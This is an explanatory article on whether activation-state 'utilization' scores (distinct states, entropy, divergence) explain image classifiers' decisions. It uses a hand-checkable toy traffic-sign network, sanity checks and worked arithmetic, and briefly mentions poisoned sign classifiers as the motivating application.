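# Do utilization measures explain a neural network's decisions?

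## The question and the ideas it rests on

A utilization measure is a score for how fully a trained neural network uses its range of possible internal patterns on a set of inputs. To compute one, a researcher runs the inputs through the network, records the pattern of outputs that one part of the network produces for each input, and counts the different patterns or measures how evenly the inputs are spread across them. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed such scores in 2022 as a way to explain image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. It is still unsettled whether the scores explain what a network does.

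Suppose the sign classifier in a self-driving car labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as a yield sign. An engineer runs pictures of clean stop signs and stop signs with the sticker through the network, finds that a certain layer produces fewer distinct patterns on the second batch, and reports this as the explanation of the error. Her count may be correct and repeatable, but the difference could still be a side effect of the real reason, or a fact about the two batches that has little to do with the label. Attackers can cause such errors on purpose. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025) describes "poisoned" models, in which someone has tampered with the training pictures so that the model reports a different sign whenever a trigger appears, such as a sticky note or an Instagram filter.

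### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations, arranged in layers. An invented network with two inputs, one middle layer of two neurons and two outputs is enough to show the parts. Real classifiers take in pixels. To keep the arithmetic short, this one receives two ready-made measurements of a sign, each between 0 and 1: *r*, how red its face is, and *o*, how closely its outline fits an octagon. The two neurons compute

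A = max(0, *r* + *o* − 1)

B = max(0, *r* − *o*)

and the two outputs are

stop score = 2A − B

yield score = B

The label is the output with the higher score, and assigning labels this way is called classification. The weights are the numbers that multiply the inputs and the neurons' outputs. The −1 in the first line is a constant that researchers usually group with the weights. In a real network, which often has millions of weights, a program trains them by adjusting them little by little until the network's labels match those that people gave to a collection of example pictures.

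A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular picture. Because of the max(0, …) step, an activation here is either zero or positive, so each neuron can be marked 1 if its activation is positive and 0 if it is zero. A layer's state is the string of marks for all its neurons. A layer of two neurons has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| Sign | *r* | *o* | A | B | State | Stop score | Yield score | Label |
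|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign, sunlight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.3 | 0.1 | stop |
| Clean stop sign, shade | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 0 | stop |
| Yield sign | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 01 | −0.4 | 0.4 | yield |
| Stop sign with sticker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 01 | −0.3 | 0.3 | yield |
| Another, with the same sticker | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 01 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yield |

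The two clean stop signs produce different states in the middle layer, while the two stickered ones produce the same state, which illustrates the engineer's finding on a small scale.

A unit is any computing element of a network whose output can be recorded. The smallest is a neuron. Image networks also have channels, which apply one set of weights at every position in the image and produce a grid of activations. A complete layer can count as a unit too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for parts whose output reduces to a single number per input, and excludes larger components.

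### The proposal and the missing tests

In *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, Bajcsy and colleagues (2022) set out to design utilization measurements for trained models and use them to explain how a model encodes its training data. They did so because explanations were lacking in applications where security and safety are at stake. In their discussion, they acknowledged that they had not run a parameter randomization test or a data randomization test, which check whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. They wrote that it "remains to be demonstrated" that the patterns reflect a true explanation. The abstract of the same group's 2025 chapter on poisoned models describes the same programme and mentions neither test.

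The usual word for a true explanation in this sense is "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. They wrote about language systems, but the definition isn't specific to them. NIST itself made much the same distinction a year before the utilization paper. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) separate "explanation accuracy", whether an explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output, from "meaningful", whether its audience understands it. They also separate explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the decision, so an explanation can be accurate even when the label is wrong.

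The small network's whole calculation is visible, so the first misread sign is easy to explain faithfully. The sticker spoiled the outline, so *o* fell to 0.3 and the sum of *r* and *o* dropped below 1. Neuron A then output zero, and the stop score lost its only positive term. The layer also produced one state instead of two across the batch, but the calculation for this sign does not depend on how many states other signs produced. Two photographs of the same clean sign in the same light would also produce one state, and the network would label both correctly. The drop in the count is still connected with the error, because neuron A outputs zero on every stickered sign and a neuron that never varies cannot add states. The count is therefore a clue to the reason for the error, but the engineer would still have to find neuron A.

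Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge wrongly believes reflects the model's reasoning. A statement such as "the layer used fewer of its states" carries some of this risk because it sounds mechanical and comes with a number.

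Faithfulness is easy to confuse with predictive power and with usefulness as a diagnostic. A drop in the count might predict errors very well without causing them. A score that reliably flags poisoned models would be useful even if it explained none of their outputs, because it only has to correlate with the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words and do their task better, even though every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

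Strict faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space. By that standard, a single counterexample or success does not settle whether utilization measures explain a network's decisions.

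### One decision, one class, one model

After a crash, an investigator may ask about a single decision, such as why the network labelled a particular sign as a yield sign. A tester may ask how the network treats stop signs as a class, and a buyer may ask about the whole model, for instance whether somebody has tampered with it. Phillips and colleagues use two categories instead of these three. Their local explanations cover one decision or a subset of decisions, and their global explanations cover the entire algorithm.

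Utilization is more informative at some of these levels than at others. In the small network, a single picture leaves the middle layer in exactly one state, so its count is always one, whether the label is right or wrong. The count becomes informative only over a batch. If the batch holds pictures of one class, the scores of all measured layers together form what the NIST papers call a class encoding, and the class encodings of every class that the model predicts form its fingerprint. Both describe how a model treats many pictures, so using them to explain one wrong label takes a further argument, which the engineer in the example skipped. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on how interpretability researchers draw conclusions, lists this kind of mistake, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, as one of four ways in which such research fails.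 The paper's example is a researcher who can decode a concept from a network's activations and reports that the network computes with it.

The "three hierarchical levels" in the 2025 chapter by Bajcsy and colleagues refer to how much of the model one measures (a single node in its computation graph, a subgraph or the whole graph). They do not specify which question the measurement answers.

### Randomizing the weights

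Nobody knows a network's true reasons, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing something that a faithful explanation must depend on and checking whether the explanation changes too.

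In a 2009 control experiment, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis identified brain regions as predicting the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. A network with random weights can serve as a similar control for utilization measures.

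Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set out the test for saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the output. They meant it to apply to any explanation method. The tester compares the explanation for the trained network with the explanation for a network that has the same layers and connections but random weights. The tester can replace all the weights at once, those of one layer only, or those of layer after layer, starting from the output. Their simplest illustration is the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A method that measures how strongly the output responds to each input returns the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

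An explanation fails if it comes out much the same on the trained network and a random one, because it does not depend on what the network learned and cannot help anyone find faults in it. The traffic-sign example shows how a count of states might fail. Suppose a random draw replaces neuron A by max(0, 0.5*r* − 0.4) and neuron B by max(0, 0.3*o* + 0.1). The clean stop signs now give the states 11 and 01, and the stickered ones both give 01. The count is still two states against one, even though this network is untrained, so the difference must come from the pictures. A different draw might have removed the difference, so a tester repeats the comparison with many random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, twenty are enough for a conventional significance test, because the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if training made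 no difference) is then 1/21, just under the customary 0.05.

Passing the randomization test is weaker evidence than failing it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise does very well on the usual version of the test, because the standard similarity index for two maps contains a covariance term, and the covariance of two unrelated noise maps is about zero. They also argued that a faithful method may rightly keep part of its output when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to some pixel, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the network's output depend on it, so the pixel should stay unimportant.

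The order of randomization matters even more for utilization. In a feedforward network, a layer's states depend only on the weights at that layer and below it. Randomizing the layers above therefore leaves its score unchanged, whether or not the score is a good measure, so a fair test has to extend the randomization down to that layer. The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the test's outcome varies with the task and the data.

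### Randomizing the labels

In the second test, the tester keeps the same training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a stop sign may be labeled "yield", and trains a new network on them. Large networks can memorize the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they classified more than 95 per cent of the shuffled training set correctly, though the networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. The tester then computes the explanation for the same test pictures on the normally trained network and on the one trained with shuffled labels.

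If the two explanations agree, the method cannot be explaining how pictures relate to their labels, because the second network had no real relation to learn. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it did not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis. If the explanations differ, the method is sensitive to that link, or at least to something that changes along with it. This second possibility is a serious problem for utilization, because a network that memorizes may well spread its pictures over more states than one that has found a general rule. A score that registered this increase would pass the test without showing which states lead to which label.

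### Intervening on a unit

Both randomization tests compare whole networks, whereas an intervention tests what a particular unit does within one network. The experimenter fixes the unit's output at some value, runs the rest of the calculation as usual, and checks the label. Removing the unit's output or fixing it at a constant is called ablation. For the clean stop sign in sunlight, holding neuron A at zero lowers the stop score from 1.3 to −0.1 while the yield score stays at 0.1, so the label flips to "yield". Holding neuron B at zero leaves the label at "stop". An intervention can also correct an error. Setting A to 0.7 on the first stickered sign raises its stop score to 1.1, above its yield score of 0.3, so the label becomes "stop".

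An explanation passes if the units it identifies affect the output more than comparable units it leaves out. The comparison is essential because enough damage anywhere will disturb a network. This test is the most relevant to whether the units can be called a "reason" for the decision, because it concerns what produces the output and not only what accompanies it.

An explanation can be right about a unit even if removing that unit alone doesn't change the network's decision. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, each sufficient alone, and when one is removed the others compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. If we give the small network a third neuron C that copies A, and change the stop score to A + C − B, every label stays the same. For the sunlit stop sign, removing A now leaves a stop score of 0.6, still well above 0.1, so the label doesn't change. Removing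 A and C together flips it. Experimenters therefore have to try removing units in groups before concluding that any of them is idle.

### Comparing with a trivial baseline

The last test leaves the network unchanged. It compares the explanation with the output of a method too simple to explain the network and checks whether the two can be told apart. For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture and needs neither a model nor training data. If a saliency map looks like the edge detector's output, then how convincing it looks is not evidence about the network.

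Suitable baselines for utilization would be the average size of a layer's activations or the variety of the pictures, measured on the raw pixels. If pixel variety separated clean from stickered stop signs as well as the count of states did, the engineer's finding would not be evidence about the layer, though it might still be useful as an alarm. If the count did clearly better, it would carry information that the pixel measure misses. Testing whether the network's output depends on that information would still require an intervention.

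## How utilization is defined and computed

The scores that NIST proposed in 2022 grew out of an earlier measure with a different purpose, deciding how large a network needs to be. In *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks*, Schaub and Hotaling (2020) wanted a measure that would give a network a higher score for doing its task well with few neurons. They borrowed the idea from psychology. In 1992 Richard Haier and colleagues reported that highly intelligent people scored better at Tetris while their brains used less energy. Such findings led to the neural efficiency hypothesis, which holds that a key factor in intelligence is the ability to perform a task with as little neural activity as possible.

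### Entropy per neuron

Schaub and Hotaling describe a neuron marked 1 as firing. They score the state of a whole layer rather than single neurons because the next layer generally receives all the outputs at once. A layer of *N* neurons has 2^*N* possible states. With 128 neurons, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, too many to list, so their program creates a bin for a state only when an input produces it.

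If *p* is the share of recordings that fall in a given state, the layer's Shannon entropy, measured in bits, is

*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the states that occur. The entropy is zero if every input produces the same state. It reaches its maximum, *N*, if all 2^*N* states occur equally often. Schaub and Hotaling interpret *E* as an estimate of the smallest number of neurons that could carry the layer's on-and-off information under a perfect code, and they define the layer's efficiency as

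η = *E* / *N*

A layer of ten neurons with an entropy of 4 bits has an efficiency of 0.4, and in principle four neurons could carry the same information. A value near zero suggests the layer has more neurons than it needs. A value near one means the layer uses almost its whole range of states, but it could also mean the layer is too small.

The measure matches the psychological hypothesis only loosely. Entropy is highest when each neuron fires on half of the inputs, independently of the others, so a layer that worked with very few neurons firing would get a low score. The measure penalizes spare neurons, but a network with few spare neurons can still be very active.

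Schaub and Hotaling score a whole network by the geometric mean of its layer efficiencies, which is the *L*th root of the product of the efficiencies of all *L* layers. *Assessing Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* (Schaub and Hotaling, 2023), the journal version of the work, justifies this choice by saying that the geometric mean is robust to outliers. That holds for unusually high values but not for values near zero. Three layers with efficiencies of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a geometric mean of 0.19, so one very wide layer can determine the result.

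They then combine the network's efficiency, η_N, with its performance *P*, usually its accuracy, in an "artificial intelligence quotient":

aIQ = (*P*^β × η_N)^(1/(β+1))

The constant β sets how much performance counts relative to efficiency. Schaub and Hotaling used β = 2, which somewhat favours accuracy. *A Simple PyTorch Tutorial*, the guide to their TensorState software, calls β a "fudge factor".

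### The experiments on handwritten digits

Schaub and Hotaling tried the measure on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with two small network designs. LeNet-300-100 has two dense layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. LeNet-5 has two convolutional layers, which are made of channels, followed by a dense one. They varied the width of each layer from 2 to 1,024 neurons in powers of two and trained every combination eleven times from different random starting weights. They then trained more networks to find the exact widths with the highest quotient, for a total of 2,575 networks of the first design and 26,269 of the second.

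The most accurate LeNet-5 had 1,024 neurons in each layer and 43 million parameters (weights and constants), and it classified 99.16 per cent of the test digits correctly. The network with the highest quotient had layers of 3, 9 and 4 neurons and 1,392 parameters, and it reached 96.84 per cent. The text gives the large network's accuracy as 99.58 per cent, in the journal version too, but this must be a misprint, because the results table has 99.16 and only that figure fits the 2.32-point gap that the text also reports.

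On a scale of 0 to 100, the large network's quotient was 24.28 and the small network's was 88.28. Their accuracies are so close that nearly all of the difference must come from efficiency. Solving the formula for network efficiency gives about 1.5 per cent for the large network and 73 per cent for the small one.

To test memorization, Schaub and Hotaling replaced some of the training labels with random ones, trained new networks, and tested them against correct labels. With 75 per cent of the labels random, a LeNet-5 with layers of 2, 8 and 8 neurons still reached 92.51 per cent accuracy, while the network with 1,024 neurons in each layer fell to 44.24 per cent. Schaub and Hotaling had predicted this difference, reasoning that a network with few spare states cannot set one aside for each mislabelled picture. Both networks also used batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer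 during training.

The result can be explained without referring to states. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about a third of the pictures of a 7 still carry the label "7", and each wrong label appears on only 7 or 8 per cent of them. The correct label is still the most common, so a network too small to memorize the exceptions does best by learning it. The networks compared also differ in both size and efficiency, so the comparison cannot show that efficiency matters apart from size. A high quotient also did not guarantee that a network had learned a general rule. On EMNIST, a larger collection of digits, the LeNet-300-100 with the highest quotient classified 58.43 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 76.21 per cent for the widest one.

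Efficiency can also rise while accuracy falls. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, here half of them. Among LeNet-5 networks with at most 16 neurons per layer, 99.33 per cent were more efficient with dropout, yet none of the LeNet-5 networks became more accurate. Schaub and Hotaling suggest that dropout added noise to the convolutional layers, and noise raises entropy.

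These results all concern how large a network should be. Schaub and Hotaling did not claim that a layer's efficiency explains why a network classifies a particular digit as a 7, and none of their experiments tested that.

### The NIST procedure

Schaub and Hotaling computed one efficiency per layer from a whole test set. The NIST researchers kept the threshold at zero and the joint state, but in *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* they computed separate scores for each class, so that a researcher can examine whether the network treats stop signs differently from yield signs.

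The first step is to choose the measuring points ("probes" in the NIST papers), the places in the network where a program records outputs. By default there is one after every step of the computation. ResNet101, a standard image classifier and the one the researchers studied most closely, has 286, because normalization, rectification and pooling steps count as well as convolutions. The researchers placed the measuring points with TensorState, software that Schaub and Hotaling had released.

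Next, the researcher runs the pictures of one class through the network (2,500 in the NIST experiments) and marks each output 1 or 0 according to a threshold. The NIST researchers set the threshold at zero because networks usually receive data centred on zero and because most activation functions, such as max(0, …), change behaviour around that value. Zero is a more natural threshold at some measuring points than at others. In ResNet101, a normalization step follows each convolution and shifts the values before any rectifier sets the negative ones to zero. The rectifier may therefore set to zero an output that was marked 1 straight after the convolution.

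The researcher then makes a histogram of how often each state occurred at each measuring point and reduces each histogram to a single utilization score. The class encoding lists these scores in the order that data pass through the network. The fingerprint is a table with one row per class and one column per measuring point. For a ResNet101 that distinguishes 75 kinds of sign, a fingerprint using all 286 measuring points contains 21,450 scores.

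Which pictures belong to a class is ambiguous. The formal definition groups pictures by the label the model predicts, but in the experiments the researchers grouped them by the sign shown. The two groupings are almost the same for an accurate, untampered model, but they differ for pictures with a trigger, because a poisoned model assigns those to a class that doesn't match the sign.

### One state per position or one per image

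A dense layer produces one list of outputs for each image and therefore one state. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a grid of outputs. TensorState treats the marks of all the channels at one grid position as a state, so the layer produces as many states per image as its grid has positions.

Recorded states accumulate quickly, as an example in TensorState's tutorial shows. The first convolutional layer of a LeNet-5 moves a 5 × 5 pixel window across a 28 × 28 pixel image. The window fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so 10,000 images yield 5,760,000 recorded states. The second convolutional layer has a smaller grid and yields 640,000, and the dense layer yields 10,000, one for each image. These totals include repeats.

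The NIST papers use "tensor-state" for the whole grid of marks that an image produces and "tensor-state value" for the pattern at one position, while Schaub and Hotaling call these a macro state and a micro state. The scores use the pattern at one position, so the number of possible states depends only on the number of channels. One ResNet101 layer that the NIST researchers examined in detail has 64 channels and a grid of 56 × 56 positions, and they take the layer to have 2⁶⁴ possible states.

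As a result, a score means different things in dense and convolutional layers. In a dense layer, it measures how much the network's response varies from one picture to the next. A convolutional layer's histogram combines small patches from all over the pictures, so a single picture can fill many bins. When the NIST researchers marked the frequent states of the 64-channel layer on pictures of two different signs, the states shared by both classes appeared mostly in blue sky and overexposed areas.

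### The three scores

Let *n* be the number of possible states at a measuring point, *K* the number of different states that occur, and *q* the share of all recordings that fall in a particular state. The scores are then:

- Distinct-state score = *K* / *n*
- Normalized entropy = (−Σ *q* log₂ *q*) / log₂ *n*
- Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *p*)

The distinct-state score ignores frequency, so a state that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a million times. Normalized entropy accounts for frequency and is the same as Schaub and Hotaling's efficiency, because log₂ *n* equals the number of neurons or channels. The divergence compares the observed shares *q* with reference shares *p*. It is the average number of extra bits per state needed to store the states in a code designed for the reference shares instead of the observed ones. The NIST researchers use a uniform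 reference, in which every possible state has the share 1/*n*, so a divergence of zero means that the layer uses all possible states equally, and larger values mean lower utilization.

The invented sign classifier, with its two neurons A and B, is small enough to score by hand. Suppose it receives eight photographs of stop signs. Five show clean signs with sharp outlines, and for these only A fires, giving the state 10. Another clean sign is more red than octagonal, so both neurons fire and the state is 11. A sign with a sticker has *r* = 0.6 and *o* = 0.3, as before, so only B fires and the state is 01. The last sign is badly faded, with *r* = 0.3 and *o* = 0.6, and neither neuron fires, giving 00.

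| State | Count | Share *q* | −*q* log₂ *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.424 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 00 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 1.549 |

All four possible states occur, so the distinct-state score is 4/4 = 1.0. The entropy is 1.549 bits out of 2, so the normalized entropy is about 0.77. For the divergence, the most common state contributes 0.625 × log₂(0.625/0.25) = 0.826 and each of the others contributes 0.125 × log₂(0.125/0.25) = −0.125, for a total of about 0.45 bits. The layer is fully used according to the distinct-state score, but the normalized entropy and the divergence reflect the fact that most of the signs share one state.

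The NIST researchers give the example of a two-neuron layer, which they say would be fully utilized if all four states "were used for predicting output labels". The distinct-state score shows only that all four states occurred.

They also list properties that a utilization measure should have. One is that the measure should not fall when a researcher adds more pictures. The distinct-state score always has this property, since a new picture cannot remove a state that has already occurred. Normalized entropy may have it on average but not in every case. For example, adding five more clean signs in state 10 to the batch changes the counts to 10, 1, 1 and 1 and lowers the normalized entropy from 0.77 to 0.57.

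### Why the last two scores carry the same information

With a uniform reference, the divergence is only another way of writing the entropy. Put *p* = 1/*n* into its definition:

Σ *q* log₂(*q* / (1/*n*)) = Σ *q* log₂ *q* + log₂ *n* × Σ *q*

The shares *q* add up to 1, and Σ *q* log₂ *q* is minus the entropy. Therefore

divergence = log₂ *n* − entropy = log₂ *n* × (1 − normalized entropy)

This holds for the eight signs, where 2 × (1 − 0.774) is again about 0.45 bits. The same relation limits the divergence to at most log₂ *n*, though the NIST researchers give its range as extending to infinity. Anyone who knows the layer's width can convert one score into the other, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation of a finding. To save computation, the researchers adopted a modified divergence that reserves an equal share of the states for each class. This modification only subtracts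 a constant from the result, the base-two logarithm of the number of classes.

The two scores can still rank different layers in opposite ways, because divergence grows with width. A layer of 64 channels with a normalized entropy of 0.33 has a divergence of about 43 bits, while a layer of ten neurons with a normalized entropy of 0.1 has a divergence of 9 bits. The wide layer is better used by entropy but much further from full use by divergence. In real networks, a curve that the NIST researchers fitted to their measurements gives an average divergence of roughly 480 bits over all measuring points for 2,500 pictures of a class, and most of this comes from the width of the layers. Comparing classes at the same measuring point avoids the problem, since the width stays the same.

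The uniform reference is a questionable ideal. Schaub and Hotaling warned that some states might well occur far more often than others in a good network, and that the best distribution might be closer to exponential. A layer with exactly that distribution would still score as underused on both entropy and divergence. Schaub and Hotaling also expected an uneven mix of classes in the data to skew the measure. The NIST procedure partly avoids this by scoring each class separately on the same number of pictures.

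### What the printed formulas say

The definitions given here differ from the formulas printed in *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*. In the paper, *q* for each state is its count divided by *n*, the number of possible states, and the first score is the sum of these values. For the eight signs, the sum is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, although the same line of the paper gives 1 as the maximum. This sum is the number of recordings divided by the number of possible states, so it would be 2 for any eight pictures, even if all of them produced the same state.

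The other two scores need probabilities, but the printed values of *q* (here 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25) do not add up to 1. They would give a normalized entropy of 0.55 instead of 0.77 and a divergence of 2.9 bits instead of 0.45. Setting the count to 1 for every state that occurs, however often, would give the intended first score, but it would make the second score equal *K*/*n* as well, so the two could never differ.

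There is good evidence for what the researchers meant. In the appendix of the same paper, they describe the first score in words as the ratio of the number of unique states to the capacity of the unit. TensorState, the software they used, calculates entropy from the observed states and takes the number of neurons as the maximum. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. It is the final report on TrojAI, a programme on tampered models run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report repeats the three formulas unchanged, but a few pages earlier, in an account of older experiments with much smaller networks, it divides each count by the number of data points in the class, which does give a probability distribution.

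The published results show that normalized entropy is not calculated by dividing counts by 2⁶⁴, the number of possible states in a 64-channel layer. In the ResNet101 layer with 64 channels, 2,500 pictures of one clean class give 56 × 56 × 2,500 = 7,840,000 recordings. The NIST researchers found 5,610,111 different states among them and reported a normalized entropy of 33.2 per cent. Dividing the counts by 2⁶⁴ would have given less than a trillionth. The distinct-state score for this layer is that small, about 3 × 10⁻¹³, because 7.84 million recordings cannot fill more than 7.84 million states. This makes the distinct-state score useless in practice for wide layers, and the researchers' detailed comparisons of ResNet101 models rely on entropy.

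### The cost of measuring

Recording the states takes much more time and memory than classifying the pictures. For ResNet101 with all 286 measuring points, the NIST researchers report an average of 0.587 seconds per picture, or about 24 minutes for the 2,500 pictures of one class. Their upper estimate of the memory needed is 140.6 GB. They multiplied the number of pictures by the number of measuring points and by 196,608 bytes, the size of an input image, which they used in place of the largest output at any point.

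At that rate, computing the fingerprint of a model with 40 classes would take over 16 hours. The researchers also report a measured time of 6.5 hours for a ResNet101 with 40 classes and 2,500 pictures per class, so the timings are best taken as rough guides. Their hardware could hold the states of about 10,000 pictures at once, enough to compare four classes. The TrojAI round they used contained 1,008 models, each with 15 to 45 classes.

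Computing time can be reduced in two ways. The first is to measure only some of the pictures and extrapolate. Using 15 per cent of the pictures cut the time from 6.5 hours to 0.9. The average divergence falls slightly as the number of pictures rises, and a logarithmic curve fitted this decline closely enough to estimate the value for the full set. The second is to use fewer measuring points. Recording only after the 34 rectifying steps of ResNet101 took 259 seconds on average, compared with 868 seconds for all 286 points. The time fell proportionally less than the number of points because it also depends on how large and complex the outputs at each point are.

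## What a count of states can and cannot tell

A fingerprint is a large table of numbers, and getting from the table to a reason for a label requires an argument. In *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, the NIST researchers state the main assumption that statistics on the states at each measuring point can give insight into the function that maps the pictures of a class to its label. They don't state most of the steps from the table to the reason, but there is a strong case for those steps.

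In the invented sign classifier, the outputs follow one simple formula as long as the state stays the same. When only neuron A fires, the stop score is 2(*r* + *o* − 1) and the yield score is 0. When only B fires, the two scores are *o* − *r* and *r* − *o*. When both fire, they are *r* + 3*o* − 2 and *r* − *o*. In a deeper network built from the same kind of step, the marks of all the neurons together select the formula. A state is therefore a partial record of which calculation the network applied to a picture, and the network uses many different calculations for a class that produces many states. Stop signs with a trigger would presumably need their own calculations, and their scores might reveal them.

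To explain decisions, the argument needs four premises:

1. The score reflects the model and not the way someone measured it.
2. The number of states, or the evenness of their spread, retains what matters about them.
3. Differences in utilization between classes track differences in how the network processes those classes.
4. Units with high or unusual utilization affect the output.

Testing premises 3 and 4 requires experiments on trained models. We can learn much about the other two from arithmetic and a few small networks. Premise 2 is easier to start with because it can be false even if the measurement is perfect.

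### Different states, same score

Marking each neuron only as firing or not firing loses information before any states are counted. In the invented classifier, a sign with *r* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.8 makes both neurons fire, and the label is "stop". A sign with *r* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.2 also makes both fire, with A at 0.1 and B at 0.7, but its stop score is −0.5 and its yield score is 0.7, so the label is "yield". The two signs share the state 11 but get different labels because the label depends on the sizes of the activations, which the marks do not record.

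Counting the states then discards which ones occurred. Suppose another layer of two neurons receives 100 stop signs and 100 yield signs, with this result:

| State | Stop signs | Yield signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 50 |
| 00 | 0 | 50 |

Each class produces two of the four possible states equally often, so both have a distinct-state score of 0.5, a normalized entropy of 0.5 and a divergence of 1 bit. Yet the classes have no state in common, and the left-hand neuron fires on every stop sign and on no yield sign. All three scores depend only on how many recordings fall in each state, so swapping one state for another never changes them.

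Something close to this happened in a real network, a ResNet101 that distinguishes 75 kinds of sign. The NIST researchers compared two classes of triangular signs that had the same colours but pointed in different directions and carried different symbols. The pattern of scores was the same for both classes, and it stayed the same when the researchers retrained the model from a new random start. In the 64-channel layer, the "parent and child" sign and the "give way" sign had normalized entropies of 33.2 and 33.6 per cent, but the frequent states inside the signs hardly overlapped. The researchers concluded that the classes differ in which states they use, while the number of states stays roughly constant. That is a sensible reading, and it implies that the scores leave out what distinguishes the two classes.

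### Same scores, opposite labels

A hidden layer's score can also stay the same while the network's decisions reverse. Multiply every weight in the last layer of the invented classifier by −1, so that

stop score = B − 2A

yield score = −B

The clean stop sign in sunlight, with A = 0.7 and B = 0.1, now has a stop score of −1.3 and a yield score of −0.1, so its label changes to "yield". The real yield sign now has a stop score of 0.4 and a yield score of −0.4, so its label changes to "stop". All five labels in the original table reverse. The middle layer's computation is the same as before, so its states and all its utilization scores are unchanged on the same pictures.

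Only a measurement taken after the last layer can detect the difference. On the five signs, the two outputs produced three states before the change (11, 10 and 01) and two after it (00 and 10). If the tester sorts pictures by predicted label, as NIST's formal definition requires, the two classes swap hidden scores because they have swapped pictures. Every hidden layer in a deeper network behaves the same way, and its score contains no information about which label its states lead to.

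Nor does the score depend on whether anything further on uses a neuron's output. Give the classifier a third neuron,

D = max(0, *r* − 0.65)

and set the weights from D to both outputs to zero. No label can change. But D fires on one of the two stickered stop signs (*r* = 0.7) and not on the other (*r* = 0.6), so these signs now produce two states, 010 and 011, where they used to produce one. The clean stop signs produce 111 and 101, which is also two. The engineer's finding, that the layer uses fewer states on stickered signs, has disappeared because of a neuron that contributes nothing to the output.

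### Same network function, different score

In the opposite failure, the score changes while the network's behaviour stays the same. Batch normalization subtracts a stored mean from each channel's outputs, divides by a stored spread, and then rescales and shifts the result. Suppose a convolution sends the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 to this step through one of its channels. With the threshold at zero, these values get both marks. Suppose we then add 3 to both the channel's bias and the stored mean. The convolution's outputs become 1, 2, 4 and 5, which all get the mark 1, and the normalization step subtracts the extra 3. Every later value in the network is unchanged for any picture, but the channel no longer adds variety to the states recorded after the convolution.

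Such a shift can even reverse the order of two classes. If the channel's outputs are −1 and 1 for one class and 2 and 4 for another, the first class has two states and the second has one. Lowering the bias and the stored mean by 3 changes the outputs to −4 and −2 for the first class and −1 and 1 for the second, so the second class now has more states. The convolutions in the standard ResNet101 have no bias, so this exact change would require adding one. The example still shows that zero is an arbitrary place to divide a convolution's outputs if a normalization step follows, and NIST's detailed comparisons use measurements of such outputs.

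### What the score is for

A defender of utilization can reply that nobody proposed these scores for single pictures. For a single picture, a dense layer's entropy is always zero and its divergence always equals the number of neurons. The NIST researchers wanted to use the scores to sort large numbers of models into clean and poisoned ones, and to narrow down where in a model to look for the patterns of a class. They also treat the full set of states as the basic description of a model, which a person can look at to check any conclusion drawn from the scores.

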